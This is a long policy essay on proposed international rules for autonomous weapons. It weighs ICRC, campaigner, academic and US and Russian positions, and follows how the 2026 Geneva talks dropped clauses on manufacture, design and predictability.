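In its working paper of August 2026, the ICRC set out what a first rule might contain. It asked governments to keep the experts' July draft as a baseline and add two clauses. One would prohibit states from developing or using autonomous weapons that are triggered by a person's presence, proximity or contact, or whose target profile represents people. The other would restrict the remaining autonomous weapons to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, missiles, military radars and warships. Earlier versions of the Geneva text included this second restriction, but the July draft did not.

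The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which an autonomous weapon aimed at people would not put civilians and wounded or surrendering soldiers at serious risk. It also worries that police would start using such weapons once armies had developed them, and that armed groups or criminals would obtain them.

Objects can change status too. A tank remains a military object, but a civilian bus that has been carrying soldiers may return to its ordinary route before a weapon locates it.

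The rest of the scheme comes from the ICRC's position paper of December 2025. The scheme would also ban autonomous weapons whose functioning and effects users cannot understand, predict and explain. It would limit how long, how widely, how often and in what situations other autonomous weapons could operate, and set requirements for their supervision. The table applies these rules to the hypothetical loitering munition in autonomous mode, assuming its recognition software is a neural network trained on images of vehicles.

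| Proposed rule | The munition in autonomous mode | What its maker would have to change |
|---|---|---|
| No unpredictable weapons | A neural network selects the target | Freeze the software before delivery and explain its choices, or use simpler sensors |
| No weapons aimed at people | Profiles cover vehicles only | Lock the profile library so that customers cannot add people |
| Only targets that are military by nature | Tanks, howitzers and military radars qualify | Turn down orders for profiles of lorries or pickups |
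| Limits on duration and area | Up to 40 minutes over 25 square kilometres at full range | Build in whatever lower ceilings states agree |
| Limit on the number of engagements | One warhead, so one strike | Nothing, unless the limit counts munitions launched together |
| No civilians or civilian objects present | It searches wherever the operator marks an area | Perhaps add maps that block towns; the rest is up to the user |
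| Supervision and deactivation where feasible, otherwise self-destruction | It destroys itself if it finds no target | Add an abort command for when the link works, and a backup that disarms the munition |

Most of these changes are cheap. The expensive ones come from the rules on predictability and on civilians.

The ICRC is particularly worried about machine-learning weapons whose functioning changes after activation, which a firm can prevent by freezing the software. Any later update that affected how the munition selects targets would then need a new legal review. But the ICRC also describes weapons that "incorporate machine learning" as likely to be unpredictable, and does not limit this to weapons that keep learning. A strict reading could ban the munition's autonomous mode outright, while a loose one might allow it if the test results were good. The difference could be worth a lot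 of money to the firm, so a treaty that left the matter open would give it a strong incentive to lobby for the loose reading.

The rule about civilians would shrink the market most. The operator can mark an area of at most 25 square kilometres. In most farmed countryside, an area that size contains at least one house, which is normally a civilian object even after its owners have fled. Autonomous mode would be lawful mainly in deserts and over small patches of empty ground, so an army that wanted it for a jammed front line through villages would have much less use for it. The rule would also stop munitions in autonomous mode from circling over villages.

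The scheme is otherwise quite lenient. The ICRC sets no numerical limit on how long a weapon may operate or how large an area it may cover. It requires supervision only "to the maximum extent feasible", so a munition that has lost its radio link to jamming may still strike, as long as it meets the other limits and can self-destruct. The firm could also avoid the whole scheme by removing the weapon's autonomous mode, just as it could avoid a production ban limited to autonomous weapons.

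On the ICRC's reading, existing law might already favour approval mode. The duty of precaution may require an army to choose a weapon that lets a person intervene before the strike, if using it is feasible and would reduce harm to civilians. Autonomous mode would then be hard to justify whenever the link works and civilians are at risk. The duty would not require approval mode in the case the firm advertises, where jamming has cut the link, but it might require the army to use a different weapon altogether.

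The ICRC also tells governments that its rules would give developers clarity and "avoid costly redesigns". This is a sensible way to win over arms-producing states. It is also close to what the structural critique would predict, since a firm that knows which features its products need can invest with more confidence.

### Amoroso and Tamburrini's strict default

The graded model that Amoroso and Tamburrini propose would restrict the munition in approval mode too. They set the required level of control according to what the human is there to do, and reject any single standard for all weapons. The Dutch government has argued that control at the planning stage can be enough, but Amoroso and Tamburrini think this gives a weapon too much freedom after launch. At the other extreme, a rule against all autonomy would ban systems such as Israel's Iron Dome, which shoots down incoming rockets and shells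 and has caused little controversy over its autonomy.

Human overseers serve partly as a fail-safe. Researchers have found image recognisers that mistook school buses for ostriches and turtles for rifles, which a soldier would be unlikely to do. Even if software makes fewer mistakes than soldiers overall, its mistakes are of a different kind, so an attentive person can catch some of them.

The human must also be accountable. A court needs proof of intent or knowledge to convict someone of a war crime. If the software chose the target, the commander can say the error was unforeseeable, and the programmer can say nobody could have tested the weapon for every battlefield. Amoroso and Tamburrini do not think state compensation can replace a criminal conviction, because it repairs damage but does not condemn the act.

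The last role is that of a moral agent. It builds on the philosopher Robert Sparrow's argument that an attack is disrespectful to the person it kills if, in a fundamental sense, nobody decided whether that person should live or die. Every such decision should therefore trace back to a human intention. The model requires the human to fill all of these roles at once, which is difficult. For example, an operator who approves a blurred image after two seconds may be formally accountable but is a poor fail-safe.

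By default, the model requires level 1 or 2 on Sharkey's scale, so a person either finds the target or chooses among several the software suggests. Armies could use less human control only where states had agreed on an exception. For example, a human with only a veto (level 4) might be enough for defensive systems that fire exclusively at objects. Approval of a single target (level 3) might be enough if planners chose the target in advance and the operator only has to confirm that nothing has changed. It might also be enough for attacks on people or crewed vehicles in places without civilians, such as deserts or the high seas. Full autonomy (level 5) would not be allowed unless the area and time were so limited that the operator had in effect chosen the target. Loitering, swarming and learned decision-making count against a weapon because they make its behaviour harder to predict.

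The munition would need an exception even in approval mode, since it loiters and the tanks it targets have crews. States might grant one for deserts. Elsewhere, the maker would have to redesign the approval screen so that the operator chooses among several vehicles or personally searches the video. Autonomous mode would be allowed, if at all, only in cases like a ten-minute search of one square kilometre of desert where scouts have just seen enemy tanks.

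A strict default also changes who benefits from deadlock. If states cannot agree on whether a new kind of weapon needs tighter control, the ICRC's scheme lets armies use it as long as it falls outside the bans and they observe the limits, which Amoroso and Tamburrini consider too open-ended. The strict default holds armies to level 1 or 2 instead. This is a clever arrangement for a body that decides by consensus, because the governments that usually block new rules would have to persuade everyone else to grant them exceptions.

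But those governments would have to accept the default first. Amoroso and Tamburrini hope that exceptions for systems like Iron Dome would soften military powers' opposition. Such exceptions might help with defensive weapons, but they offer very little to an army that wants to attack under jamming.

The proposed treaty would also cover development. It has a part on training and another on "control by design", which would require developers to build systems that give operators an understandable account of why the software suggests a target. States would have to notify each other of any exception they wanted and justify it. These provisions would not limit how many weapons a firm can make.

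### What campaigners asked for in 2026

Stop Killer Robots wanted states to launch negotiations in 2026 and finish them within a year. In its August paper, it asked them to start from the Geneva text and add a ban on anti-personnel systems during the negotiations. It also warned that states were focusing so much on compliance with international law that they risked playing down the broader importance of meaningful human control. According to Digital Watch's *Stop Killer Robots*, the coalition's general demands are to ban systems that do not allow meaningful human control and all systems that use sensors to target humans, and to regulate the "design, development, and use" of the others.

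Human Rights Watch made similar requests but paid more attention to the wording. In its January *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026), it objected that the draft's prohibitions largely repeated existing humanitarian law. The draft called on states to ensure control but did not clearly make a weapon without it illegal, so Human Rights Watch asked for an explicit ban on systems that inherently lack meaningful human control.

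Both organisations tried to strengthen the measures on legal review, testing and training. The draft said that states should take these measures "in addition to their legal obligations", and Human Rights Watch wanted delegates to delete that phrase so that the measures would not carry less weight than the rest. The Stop Killer Robots coalition asked for the same deletion in its March statement, *Box IV* (2026), because it wanted states to turn the text into a binding instrument.

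These demands cover development, since they would govern how engineers design and test a weapon, but they have much less to do with production. A ban on anti-personnel systems would presumably discourage firms from making them, but the word "production", which was part of the coalition's goal in 2017, does not appear in its August 2026 paper. The ICRC's proposed ban covers developing and using weapons aimed at people, but likewise does not mention manufacture, stockpiling or sale. Read literally, it would let a government buy such weapons from a country outside the treaty and keep them in a depot. Neither the ICRC nor the two campaigning organisations asked in these papers for any limit on how many permitted weapons a firm may build.

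The Stop Killer Robots coalition reports that, outside its treaty demands, it has become more deliberate about engaging the investors and financial institutions that pay for production. Its stated aim is to make them aware that there is no agreed definition of an autonomous weapon and no binding framework, which is much milder than the pledge not to invest that Acheson wants.

### The charge of settling for too little

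A treaty that kept autonomous weapons away from civilians would protect some of them however many factories stayed open, and those civilians may not be able to wait for the end of militarism. This is the best reply to anyone who objects that the campaign gave up the one demand that would have affected the arms industry. A group can also ask for both the smaller rule and the larger one, as WILPF does.

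In Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a statement from 1 September, Bonnie Docherty urged delegates to adopt the draft as it stood or in a stronger form, arguing that a weaker text would undo their progress. She also wanted a ban on systems that target people and references to human rights law, but said these changes "can wait for negotiations".

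Four days later, delegates adopted a weaker text. The cuts, made largely at the insistence of states including Russia and the United States, removed references to predictability and explainability, among other things. Delegates had already deleted such language once, by December 2025, and then restored it. In August the ICRC had called it essential. Human Rights Watch objected to the cuts but still considered the text "a sufficient foundation for launching negotiations".

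The answer to the critics is weakest here. Campaigners who accept each reduction for the sake of the next stage never have to say at what point the rule would no longer be worth having. Article 36 had expected states to weaken the text during that session and thought agreement unlikely, given how they interpreted the consensus procedure (*Comments on 26 July rolling text*, 2024). A starting text is not a treaty, and negotiators could restore what delegates removed, as they did once before, but they would represent the same governments.

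In November 2026 the United States and Russia opposed even a mandate to negotiate, which weakens the main reason for seeking only a rule on use, that governments will agree to it. If the largest producers resist such a rule about as firmly as they would resist a ban on production, asking for less has gained no concessions from them.

Supporters could also use Article 8 of the CCW, which, as Stop Killer Robots explains, lets a majority of the parties (65 or more) have the UN convene a conference to negotiate a new protocol. Already, 70 parties say they want negotiations. But this route would weaken the case for moderation, because many of the compromises in the Geneva text are there to win over objectors, and states ready to proceed without the objectors would have less reason to keep them. These states could ban anti-personnel weapons immediately and perhaps add rules on manufacture and sale,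 but the group would then probably lose some members, because some states that support negotiations want autonomous weapons for their own armies.

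## The case that existing law is enough

The United States and Russia, which were among the governments that opposed a negotiating mandate in November 2026, hold that international humanitarian law already makes people responsible for what autonomous weapons do. They see no need for a new control requirement, let alone a ban on production.

### What the United States and Russia argue

The argument that existing law is enough starts from the fact that humanitarian law places duties on states and people, not on machines. In a 2024 submission to the UN Secretary-General, the United States reasons that the commander, not the weapon, must therefore judge whether a target is lawful, and remains answerable however much the software does afterwards. The chair of the Geneva talks told Al-Monitor (2026) that other states want new rules to close accountability gaps in a law that does not bind machines.

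The United States' *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018), a working paper for the Geneva experts, argues that control over a weapon helps a commander meet these duties but "is not, and should not be, an end in itself". It focuses mainly on whether force carries out the commander's intentions and whether people exercise judgement. An operator who approves strikes by reflex may have full control of the weapon but uses very little judgement. Automation can also take control away from a person and still serve their intentions. For example, one US Air Force system takes over an aircraft that is about to hit the ground, then returns control to the pilot.

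The disagreement with Article 36 is partly about wording, since Article 36 used almost the same example of a person pressing a button to show what doesn't count as meaningful control. Since 2012, the United States has had a similar rule of its own, a Defense Department directive requiring weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". With some exceptions, senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before forces receive it. The practical dispute is whether other states should have any say in what counts as appropriate.

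The 2018 paper argues that technology would soon make any international standard obsolete. The directive's history counts against this, because the United States described a "high degree of policy continuity" when the department updated the directive in 2023. A rule about human judgement can evidently last a decade, though limits on particular kinds of software might not.

The United States also expects autonomy to save civilians. Software that combines data from several sensors may mistake fewer people for targets, and better information may let commanders wait longer before they order a strike. New restrictions could therefore leave armies with older, "dumb" weapons that do more harm. This argument is plausible for a single strike, but the total harm also depends on how many strikes an army makes, and a cheap, precise weapon may encourage more of them.

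The United States and six allies have proposed draft articles that spell out what existing law requires. The articles would forbid designing autonomous weapons to target civilians, or to carry out attacks for which commanders would not be responsible. Otherwise, soldiers could rely on the software if they did so in good faith and with due diligence. The standard of diligence would depend on the software's expected performance, the alternatives and the urgency of the situation. By 2025 the sponsors also included Czechia and the three Baltic states, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2025).

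Under these articles, an officer who wanted to launch the hypothetical loitering munition over farmland in autonomous mode would have to consider how often it mistakes tractors for tanks, whether the radio link allows approval mode, and the consequences of a delay. The articles set no fixed limit on area or time, so two careful officers could reach opposite decisions and both claim to have complied.

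Russia told the experts in 2021 that the law does not need to be modernised, and has since repeated this (Russia, 2024). It treats the form of human control as a matter for each state to decide. The Lieber Institute's *No New Rules Needed* (2026), by Gerald Mako, lists the methods Russia considers adequate, including limits on targets, area and time, realistic testing, operator training and a way to deactivate the weapon. Russia also says that autonomous weapons may comply with the law better than people because they are not affected by fatigue or stress.

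Mako compares this with the war in Ukraine. Russian forces control some drones through fibre-optic cables, which cannot be jammed, so the operator can watch the target and abort the strike. Some operators have used these drones to hunt civilians. In 2025 short-range drones killed 577 civilians and injured 3,288, which was 120 percent more casualties than in 2024. Mako concludes that Russia's AI-assisted weapons have so far weakened compliance, particularly without strong international rules and standards for meaningful human control. The evidence discredits the idea that Russia can be trusted to supervise itself, but it is weaker support for a control requirement, because the operators who hunted civilians already had close control of their drones and used it to commit crimes.

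The CCW itself also counts against the existing-law view, since states would not have needed a protocol on blinding lasers if general principles made specific rules unnecessary. WILPF reports that some delegations objected to terms in the Geneva draft because they are not already in humanitarian law. Pakistan replied that the test should be whether the safeguards can meet present challenges.

### Heller's case against the ideal soldier

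Critics compare autonomous weapons with soldiers who do not exist, according to the international lawyer Kevin Jon Heller in *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023). His argument has five steps:

1. Critics picture a soldier who sees accurately, reasons well and keeps fear and anger in check.
2. Real soldiers in combat are tired, frightened and biased, and training does little to cure the biases.
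3. Someone who supervises a weapon during a battle has most of the same limits, and may also trust the machine too much or too little.
4. Sensors and software are far more likely to improve than human judgement is.
5. Autonomous weapons will therefore probably come to obey the law better than soldiers do, and insisting on human control in battle would throw that advantage away.

Heller cites an estimate that misidentification caused 70 percent of civilian deaths in Afghanistan and Iraq. As an example of too little trust in machines, he describes how the crew of the American warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner after ignoring data from their combat system that showed the aircraft was climbing.

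Heller recommends "meaningful human certification" instead of control, an idea he takes from the engineer M.L. Cummings. Before a battle, people choose a lawful target or class of targets and check that the weapon can attack it at least as well as soldiers could. Sharkey wanted people to think slowly and deliberately at the moment of attack, but Heller thinks combat makes that almost impossible, so he moves the deliberation to a calmer time. But people who certify a weapon in the morning cannot know whether refugees will enter the area that afternoon.

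Heller also thinks critics exaggerate the accountability gap, which matters only if it is larger than the one that already exists with human soldiers. A soldier who kills a civilian by honest mistake normally commits no war crime. When many people have worked on a weapon, prosecutors may struggle to find the one who misused it. But the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia ruled that a court can hold a commander responsible without identifying the perpetrator, as long as the perpetrator belonged to a group under that commander's control. This ruling deals well with deliberate crimes but does less to address Amoroso and Tamburrini's worry, because more deaths may count as honest mistakes as software makes more of the choices.

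Schwarz and Renic (2025), in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*, deny that critics idealise soldiers. They argue that the laws of war were made for flawed human beings who can understand what it means to kill, which a machine cannot do however accurate it is. Heller regards such objections as articles of faith that no evidence could refute, and Schwarz and Renic say the same of his confidence that machines will one day behave better.

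They also accuse Heller of comparing real soldiers with an imaginary machine. One of his figures for object recognition, 94.78 percent, comes from a company's own material. Another, "nearly 95%", comes from a promotional video for a product that detects concealed weapons in places like shopping malls.

Even if such a figure held up in battle, it could be much less reassuring than it sounds. Suppose the munition searches an area with 2 tanks and 98 tractors, and its software classifies 95 percent of each correctly. On average, it would recognise 1.9 tanks and mistake 4.9 tractors for tanks. Since it strikes the first match, it would be more likely to hit a tractor than a tank.

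Schwarz and Renic want to judge systems by what they do now. They cite Project Maven, an American targeting programme in which a person might approve up to 80 targets an hour, or one every 45 seconds, as evidence that armies use AI for speed and volume. Heller could cite the same case, because a person approves every target, yet the approval appears to be worth little.

Heller gives good reasons not to assume that a human in the loop will protect civilians. He does not show that today's autonomous weapons would protect them better, and he concedes that they may not. His argument also does not quite support the governments' position, because a binding duty to certify that a weapon performs at least as well as soldiers would be a new rule.

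### Wood on control before launch

The philosopher Nathan Wood (2026) accepts that weapons should be under meaningful human control. In *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, he argues that a weapon can be under such control even when nobody can oversee or recall it after launch.

Wood first complains that some definitions of control are "bans in disguise". If a person has to direct every individual attack, no weapon may act autonomously, even to defend against incoming missiles. A United Nations transcript records a delegate in Geneva making a similar objection to wording that seemed to demand constant human control. Wood is a little unfair to Article 36, which allowed one attack to include several targets.

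Wood also points out that people control many things they are not watching. A thermostat changes the heating by itself, but on behalf of whoever set it. A soldier who throws a grenade into a building cannot steer the fragments, yet still controls the grenade.

People can control an autonomous weapon by limiting beforehand what it can do. They can choose its range and warhead, the place and time of the attack, and the sensor readings that count as a target. Wood imagines an anti-tank weapon that can tell tanks from cars but not from bulldozers. Its users could keep it away from farms and building sites, launch it at night, or also require a camera match. Wood calls a weapon "will-extending" when its users understand it well enough to foresee what it will do, because it then carries out a decision they have made.

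Decision-support software can have the opposite effect. An analyst who defers to its recommendations has handed the decision to the software, even though a human still gives the order. Wood calls such systems "will-offloading". The term would also fit the munition in approval mode if its operator were in a hurry.

The problem with Wood's idea of control is that it excludes very little. He says that someone who fires a gun blindly into the air controls the gun but uses it negligently. By the same reasoning, an officer who sends the munition over a crowded market controls it. Wood does require users to be competent, but much of the protection for civilians must then come from the duties of distinction and precaution, as the United States says it should.

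Wood also assumes that states act in good faith, rules out weapons that keep learning in the field, and says he is not necessarily arguing for autonomous weapons. His precautions look a lot like the limits the ICRC proposes. The ICRC wants to make them binding, while Wood treats them as the user's responsibility, which is enough only if the user is as conscientious as he assumes.

### From control to command

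In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) would replace the word "control" with "command". They argue that "control" assumes machines with little autonomy and people who micromanage them, and that it keeps armies from gaining military advantages. Australian military doctrine defines control as authority over part of what subordinates do. Command is broader and includes responsibility, accountability, decision-making and leadership.

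Their model is "mission command", in which leaders set the purpose, the acceptable risk and the desired outcome, and subordinates work out how to achieve it. For instance, a commander might assign a group of munitions to stop howitzers shelling a town before dawn, and let the software divide up the search and choose the targets.

Armies give human subordinates this freedom because the subordinates share the commander's understanding of the mission and can show initiative. An army can also court-martial them. Hepworth and colleagues themselves find that machines can meet several principles of mission command only in some contexts. Mission command would also widen the software's options, whereas Wood wants to narrow them before launch. As a legal standard, mission command would probably be looser than the Geneva wording, since almost any weapon has a commander.

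They offer the idea to engineers and military practitioners, not as treaty language. Still, changing a standard because it held back military advantage is what one would expect if the structural critique is right.

### What the view implies for production

Existing law lets a state build any number of autonomous weapons, provided each type is lawful. The United States wants to encourage the development of more precise weapons, and it stated in a 2018 paper that if a technology protects civilians, developing it is likely to be more ethical than refraining.

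The United States also doubts that security concerns call for arms control. It says responsible states have deployed autonomous weapons for years without causing escalation, and that losing an unmanned machine puts less pressure on a government to respond than losing lives. But most of its examples are defensive systems such as Phalanx and Patriot, which are a poor guide to what would happen if a country placed ten thousand loitering munitions near a border.

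Law does not fully explain the American position. In November 2025 a UN General Assembly committee voted 166 to 5 for a resolution on military AI, with the United States and Russia among the five opposed. Klare (2025) notes in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* that the United States had supported a similar resolution a year earlier. This time the United States warned of "centralized control over a critical technology". Klare connects the vote with President Trump's aim of dominance in AI and with technology executives' complaints about international controls. The change of president is enough to explain the change in vote, but the American objection was about who controls the technology, which fits the structural critique better than the legal argument.

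Governments that defend existing law and structural critics both doubt that a control clause would add much. The governments think commanders already have the relevant duties, while the critics think production would continue. More importantly, Heller shares WILPF's concern that weapons which spare soldiers and foreign civilians will make democracies readier to go to war. He finds this the most persuasive objection but still rejects a ban, because it would expose soldiers to avoidable danger even when they were defending their own country, and because the same objection applies to most weapons of the past century. WILPF would probably agree that it applies to those weapons and want to get rid of them too.

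The United States and Russia would have little reason to resist a control clause, though, if it added nothing to existing law. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026) describes the United States as unwilling to accept fixed thresholds that could constrain military operations, and both states pushed for cuts to the 2026 text. They apparently expect a strict clause to limit what they can do, possibly including which weapons they buy. A clause without fixed thresholds might not change their plans.

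## Whether the drafted rules reach design and production

On 3 September 2026, with a day and a half of the talks left, the chair removed the clause on manufacturing autonomous weapons from the Geneva draft. The paragraph on design and development was also gone by the time the experts adopted their report. These removals fit the critics' claim that control requirements do not restrict production, but the manufacturing clause would have stopped very few weapons. Two older rules that apply before anyone uses a weapon, the duty of legal review and an American directive, probably have more influence on what firms build.

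### The manufacturing clause of December 2025

The Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS) provisionally agreed on its rolling text of 18 December 2025, on the understanding that no part had consensus until the whole text did. Under one clause, "States shall refrain from manufacturing, otherwise acquiring, stockpiling, or transferring LAWS" that cannot comply with humanitarian law. States could keep or acquire the minimum number needed for training and developing countermeasures, but would have to destroy them afterwards.

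This rule does restrict production, but it covers only weapons that nobody can use lawfully, so a weapon passes if it has even one lawful setting. The hypothetical loitering munition passes easily, because an officer could lawfully send it after a column of tanks in empty desert. Even a crude munition that dived at any hot engine might pass for the same reason. Firms could build any number of the weapons that passed.

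The clause did not mention human control, but the same part of the draft stated that context-appropriate human judgement and control "is needed" to ensure that the use of these weapons complies with the law. A lawyer could combine the two provisions to argue that a weapon built so that nobody can control it has no lawful use, and that states therefore must not manufacture it. Only this argument could have allowed the control requirement to stop production. Human Rights Watch complained in January that the draft did not clearly make a weapon without control illegal, which in effect was a complaint that this argument was too uncertain.

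Two other parts of the December text covered the period before use. One required states to take the prohibitions and control measures "into account in the design, development, and use" of the weapons, which is not very demanding. Under the other, states "should" conduct legal reviews, test the weapons in realistic simulations, ensure human control across the life cycle and reduce automation bias. Most of the measures that an engineer would notice were therefore only recommended.

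### How the text changed in 2026

The July draft went further into design. The chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, circulated it on 7 July, according to the document list of the UN's disarmament office, UNODA (2026). It kept the manufacturing clause and also required the weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. Engineers have to plan for these properties early, because it is hard to make a finished neural network explainable. The ICRC called both provisions essential in August, so it did want to keep a manufacturing rule for weapons with no lawful use, although its own proposed ban on anti-personnel weapons did not mention manufacture.

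In March the United States refused the term "human control" altogether and offered "good faith human judgement and care" instead, the Lieber Institute reports. When the final session began on 31 August, delegates first argued about word order. The chair proposed replacing "human judgement and control" with "control and human judgement". Israel supported the change because the old phrase suggested continuous human control over a weapon in operation. According to an automatic transcript published by the United Nations, its delegate argued that people can also exercise judgement through system design, operating parameters and mission planning. Britain similarly said that human mechanisms are only one part of the controls a state may need.

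This is a reasonable description of how weapons work, and Horowitz and Scharre had already counted design and testing as part of meaningful control. But if a design decision counts as human judgement, some of the required human role happens at the factory, months or years before an attack. That makes rules about design more important, yet delegates spent the following days removing them.

The manufacturing clause was the first to be removed. On 3 September, according to another transcript, from the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), the chair explained that some delegations could not accept "shall" because it implied a treaty. Replacing it with "should" risked weakening obligations that states already had, so he deleted the clause and said it might return in future negotiations.

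Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Chile, Cuba, Germany, Ireland, New Zealand and the Philippines expressed regret or concern. Germany wanted the record to show that it still considered manufacture, acquisition, stockpiling and transfer integral to any future negotiations, but did not withhold its consent.

These supporters of a treaty defended the rules on use much harder than a rule on production, which they were evidently prepared to let go. That afternoon Russia asked to replace "it is prohibited in all circumstances to use" with "must not be used" in the clause on inherently unlawful weapons, and called the change stylistic. According to a United Nations transcript, Norway, Switzerland, Austria, Panama and Peru all objected, and Cuba said it could not accept any dilution of the prohibition. Norway conceded that the two versions meant more or less the same thing.

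Structural critics can cite the clause's removal as some support for their view, but it doesn't show that the arms industry was responsible. The chair described an objection to a verb, and states with no arms industry might share that objection. Dropping the clause may also have seemed a minor concession because it had so little practical effect.

The next dispute was over the paragraph on design and development. Russia called it redundant and wanted it deleted. Brazil replied that the design phase is the most critical for ensuring that a weapon complies later, and Mexico refused to accept even a weaker version. Pakistan pointed out that if the paragraph was merely redundant, keeping it would do very little harm. Russia would accept some mention of design, and offered a sentence from the experts' 2019 report about considering the risk of civilian casualties during design, development, testing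 and deployment. Under that sentence, developers would have had to consider risks, whereas the existing paragraph required them to take particular prohibitions and measures into account.

The chair had already cut the four technical requirements to three by dropping "explainable". The United States preferred to delete the rest, and Israel agreed, objecting especially to "traceable" because the standard was unclear. Turkey said that absolute predictability is unrealistic for learning systems. Pakistan answered that nobody was asking for absolute predictability, and Switzerland asked how an army could comply with the law if it could not predict a weapon's effects. Switzerland's argument justifies a requirement to predict effects. An army might meet that requirement by restricting where it uses the weapon, whereas traceability and explainability would have obliged the firm to build something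 different.

Delegates also disagreed about software updates. The draft called for a legal review when a modification significantly affected how a weapon selects its targets. Russia wanted to delete this provision, and the United States called it unacceptable as drafted. The provision would have mattered for the munition because its maker could use an update to add target profiles or restore a deleted autonomous mode.

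### The adopted report

The experts adopted their report on the night of 4 September. Human Rights Watch reports that the final version removed references to design and development, to ethical considerations, and to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. The table compares these changes with the earlier drafts.

| Subject | December 2025 | July 2026 | 3 September 2026 | Adopted report |
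|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human role | Human judgement and control needed for lawful use | Kept, with four practical measures | "Control and human judgement" | Control and human judgement still required |
| Manufacture, stockpiling and transfer | States "shall refrain" if the weapon has no lawful use | Kept | Deleted by the chair | No replacement in the chair's summary |
| Design and development | States must take the rules into account | Kept | Kept, but Russia wants it deleted | Deleted, according to Human Rights Watch |
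| Technical properties | Users can adequately anticipate effects | Predictable, reliable, traceable, explainable | "Explainable" dropped | All four dropped, according to Human Rights Watch |
| Legal reviews | States "should" conduct them | States "must", "as appropriate" | States "must", under their own obligations | Kept, under each state's own obligations |

The record of the talks supports most of Human Rights Watch's account. Russia had asked to delete the language on design, and the United States and Israel had asked to delete the language on technical properties. The December text had also included a call for "due regard for ethical considerations" when people assess a weapon's effects, a reference of the kind that was later removed.

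The adopted report is still somewhat relevant to the period before a weapon is used. According to the United Nations, when the chair presented it to the preparatory meeting for the review conference, he described measures to reduce risk at various stages of a weapon's life cycle. These measures were based on a requirement that people can understand the weapon's use and its anticipated effects. This is weaker than requiring predictability and explainability, but a ministry could still use it to demand proper tests and manuals from a supplier. Human Rights Watch also says the report narrowed its scope from all international law to humanitarian law. The chair referred to "international law applicable in armed conflict", which is probably a little broader than humanitarian law.

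A few hours before adoption, the chair also put on record that the definition depends on what a system "is capable of", and that the experts had not adopted proposals based on its design purpose or primary function. A firm therefore could not take the munition outside the definition by marketing approval mode as its main function if autonomous mode was still available. This gives designers a reason to leave out autonomous mode, but only if states attach demanding rules to weapons within the definition.

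Turkey, a large exporter of armed drones, said in a statement prepared for the report's adoption but delivered beforehand that references to control and human judgement "do not establish new legal standards beyond existing IHL" (international humanitarian law). It said they did not require constant direct control of a weapon either. According to the United Nations transcript, Turkey added that nothing in the report should affect states' ability to pursue "legitimate research, development and industrial activities". It also ruled out any duty to share source code or training data.

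One state's interpretation does not bind the others. The ICRC had also told delegates that control over a weapon's effects was not a new standard, but it concluded that the practical measures were already the minimum and could not be optional. Turkey's statement is still the clearest example in these talks of the outcome structural critics expect, in which a government accepts the language of human control on the understanding that its arms industry can carry on as before.

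### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

Support for a binding treaty grew quickly before the review conference in November. In September 2025, 42 states were ready to move towards negotiations on the basis of the rolling text, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Group of governmental experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025). A year later there were 76. Halfway through the conference, Stop Killer Robots reported that 98 states supported a legally binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). Mills (2026) puts the number pushing for a binding agreement at over 100 in *UN Robot Arms Talks Collapse, No Binding Treaty Until 2028*.

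These figures do not all measure the same thing, because a government can favour a binding instrument in principle without being ready to negotiate from this text. If all 98 states were parties to the CCW, they would make up about three quarters of its 128 members, but that was not enough under the consensus rule. Mills names Russia, the United States and Israel as the opponents of a binding treaty.

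Austria had warned in September that another mandate only to deliberate would not solve any of the outstanding issues. The new mandate uses "elaborate" instead of "negotiate", so the experts will keep drafting until 2028 without a commitment to produce a treaty. The conference asked the experts to recommend whether the result should be legally binding, according to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese news report.

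The chair deleted the manufacturing clause because "shall" sounded too much like a treaty and "should" too little like existing law. Delegates cannot easily choose between the two verbs until they know what kind of document they are writing. The conference postponed that decision, which makes the clause harder to restore. Germany and Ireland can raise manufacture again before 2028, but delegates will probably have the same argument.

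In March, RSIS (2026), a Singapore institute that took part in the talks, attributed the continuing disagreement to geopolitical tensions and defence industry interests. This observer's judgement about motives supports the structural critique. In the September debates, the objectors spoke mostly about law and military practicality. A government would have good reason to speak that way whether it was protecting its manufacturers or sincerely believed the legal argument.

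### Legal reviews before purchase

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states parties to review new weapons and determine whether international law would prohibit their use "in some or all circumstances".

If reviewers find that a weapon would be unlawful in all circumstances, the purchase should stop. If it would be unlawful only in some, the state can buy it and tell its forces where not to use it. The munition would almost certainly fall into the second category. A legal review can therefore end a project, but for most weapons it leads to conditions of use that don't stop the purchase.

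The outcome of a weapons review depends heavily on what use the reviewers assume. Singapore's delegate told the experts that the ICRC's commentaries accept an assessment based on a weapon's normal, intended or expected use. This is sensible, since somebody could misuse any weapon. But it gives considerable influence to whoever describes the expected use, which for a new product is often the firm. If the firm markets the weapon for strikes on tanks in open country, reviewers may have little reason to test how its software performs around tractors.

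Reviewers also need evidence about performance, but the supplier may have both the best data and an interest in presenting them favourably, as with the company accuracy figure that Heller cited. The December text would not have helped much, because it encouraged states to exchange review practices voluntarily, while "bearing in mind" national security and commercial restrictions on proprietary information.

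A ministry can get better evidence by asking for it in the contract. A note on UNODA's page for a March event by SIPRI, a Stockholm research institute, describes procurement as the phase when states specify how people and machines will interact, conduct legal reviews and check that systems work. The ministry can demand access to test results, insist on a locked library of target profiles, and refuse to pay until its own engineers have repeated the trials. But a government in a hurry may do none of this and still consider the review complete.

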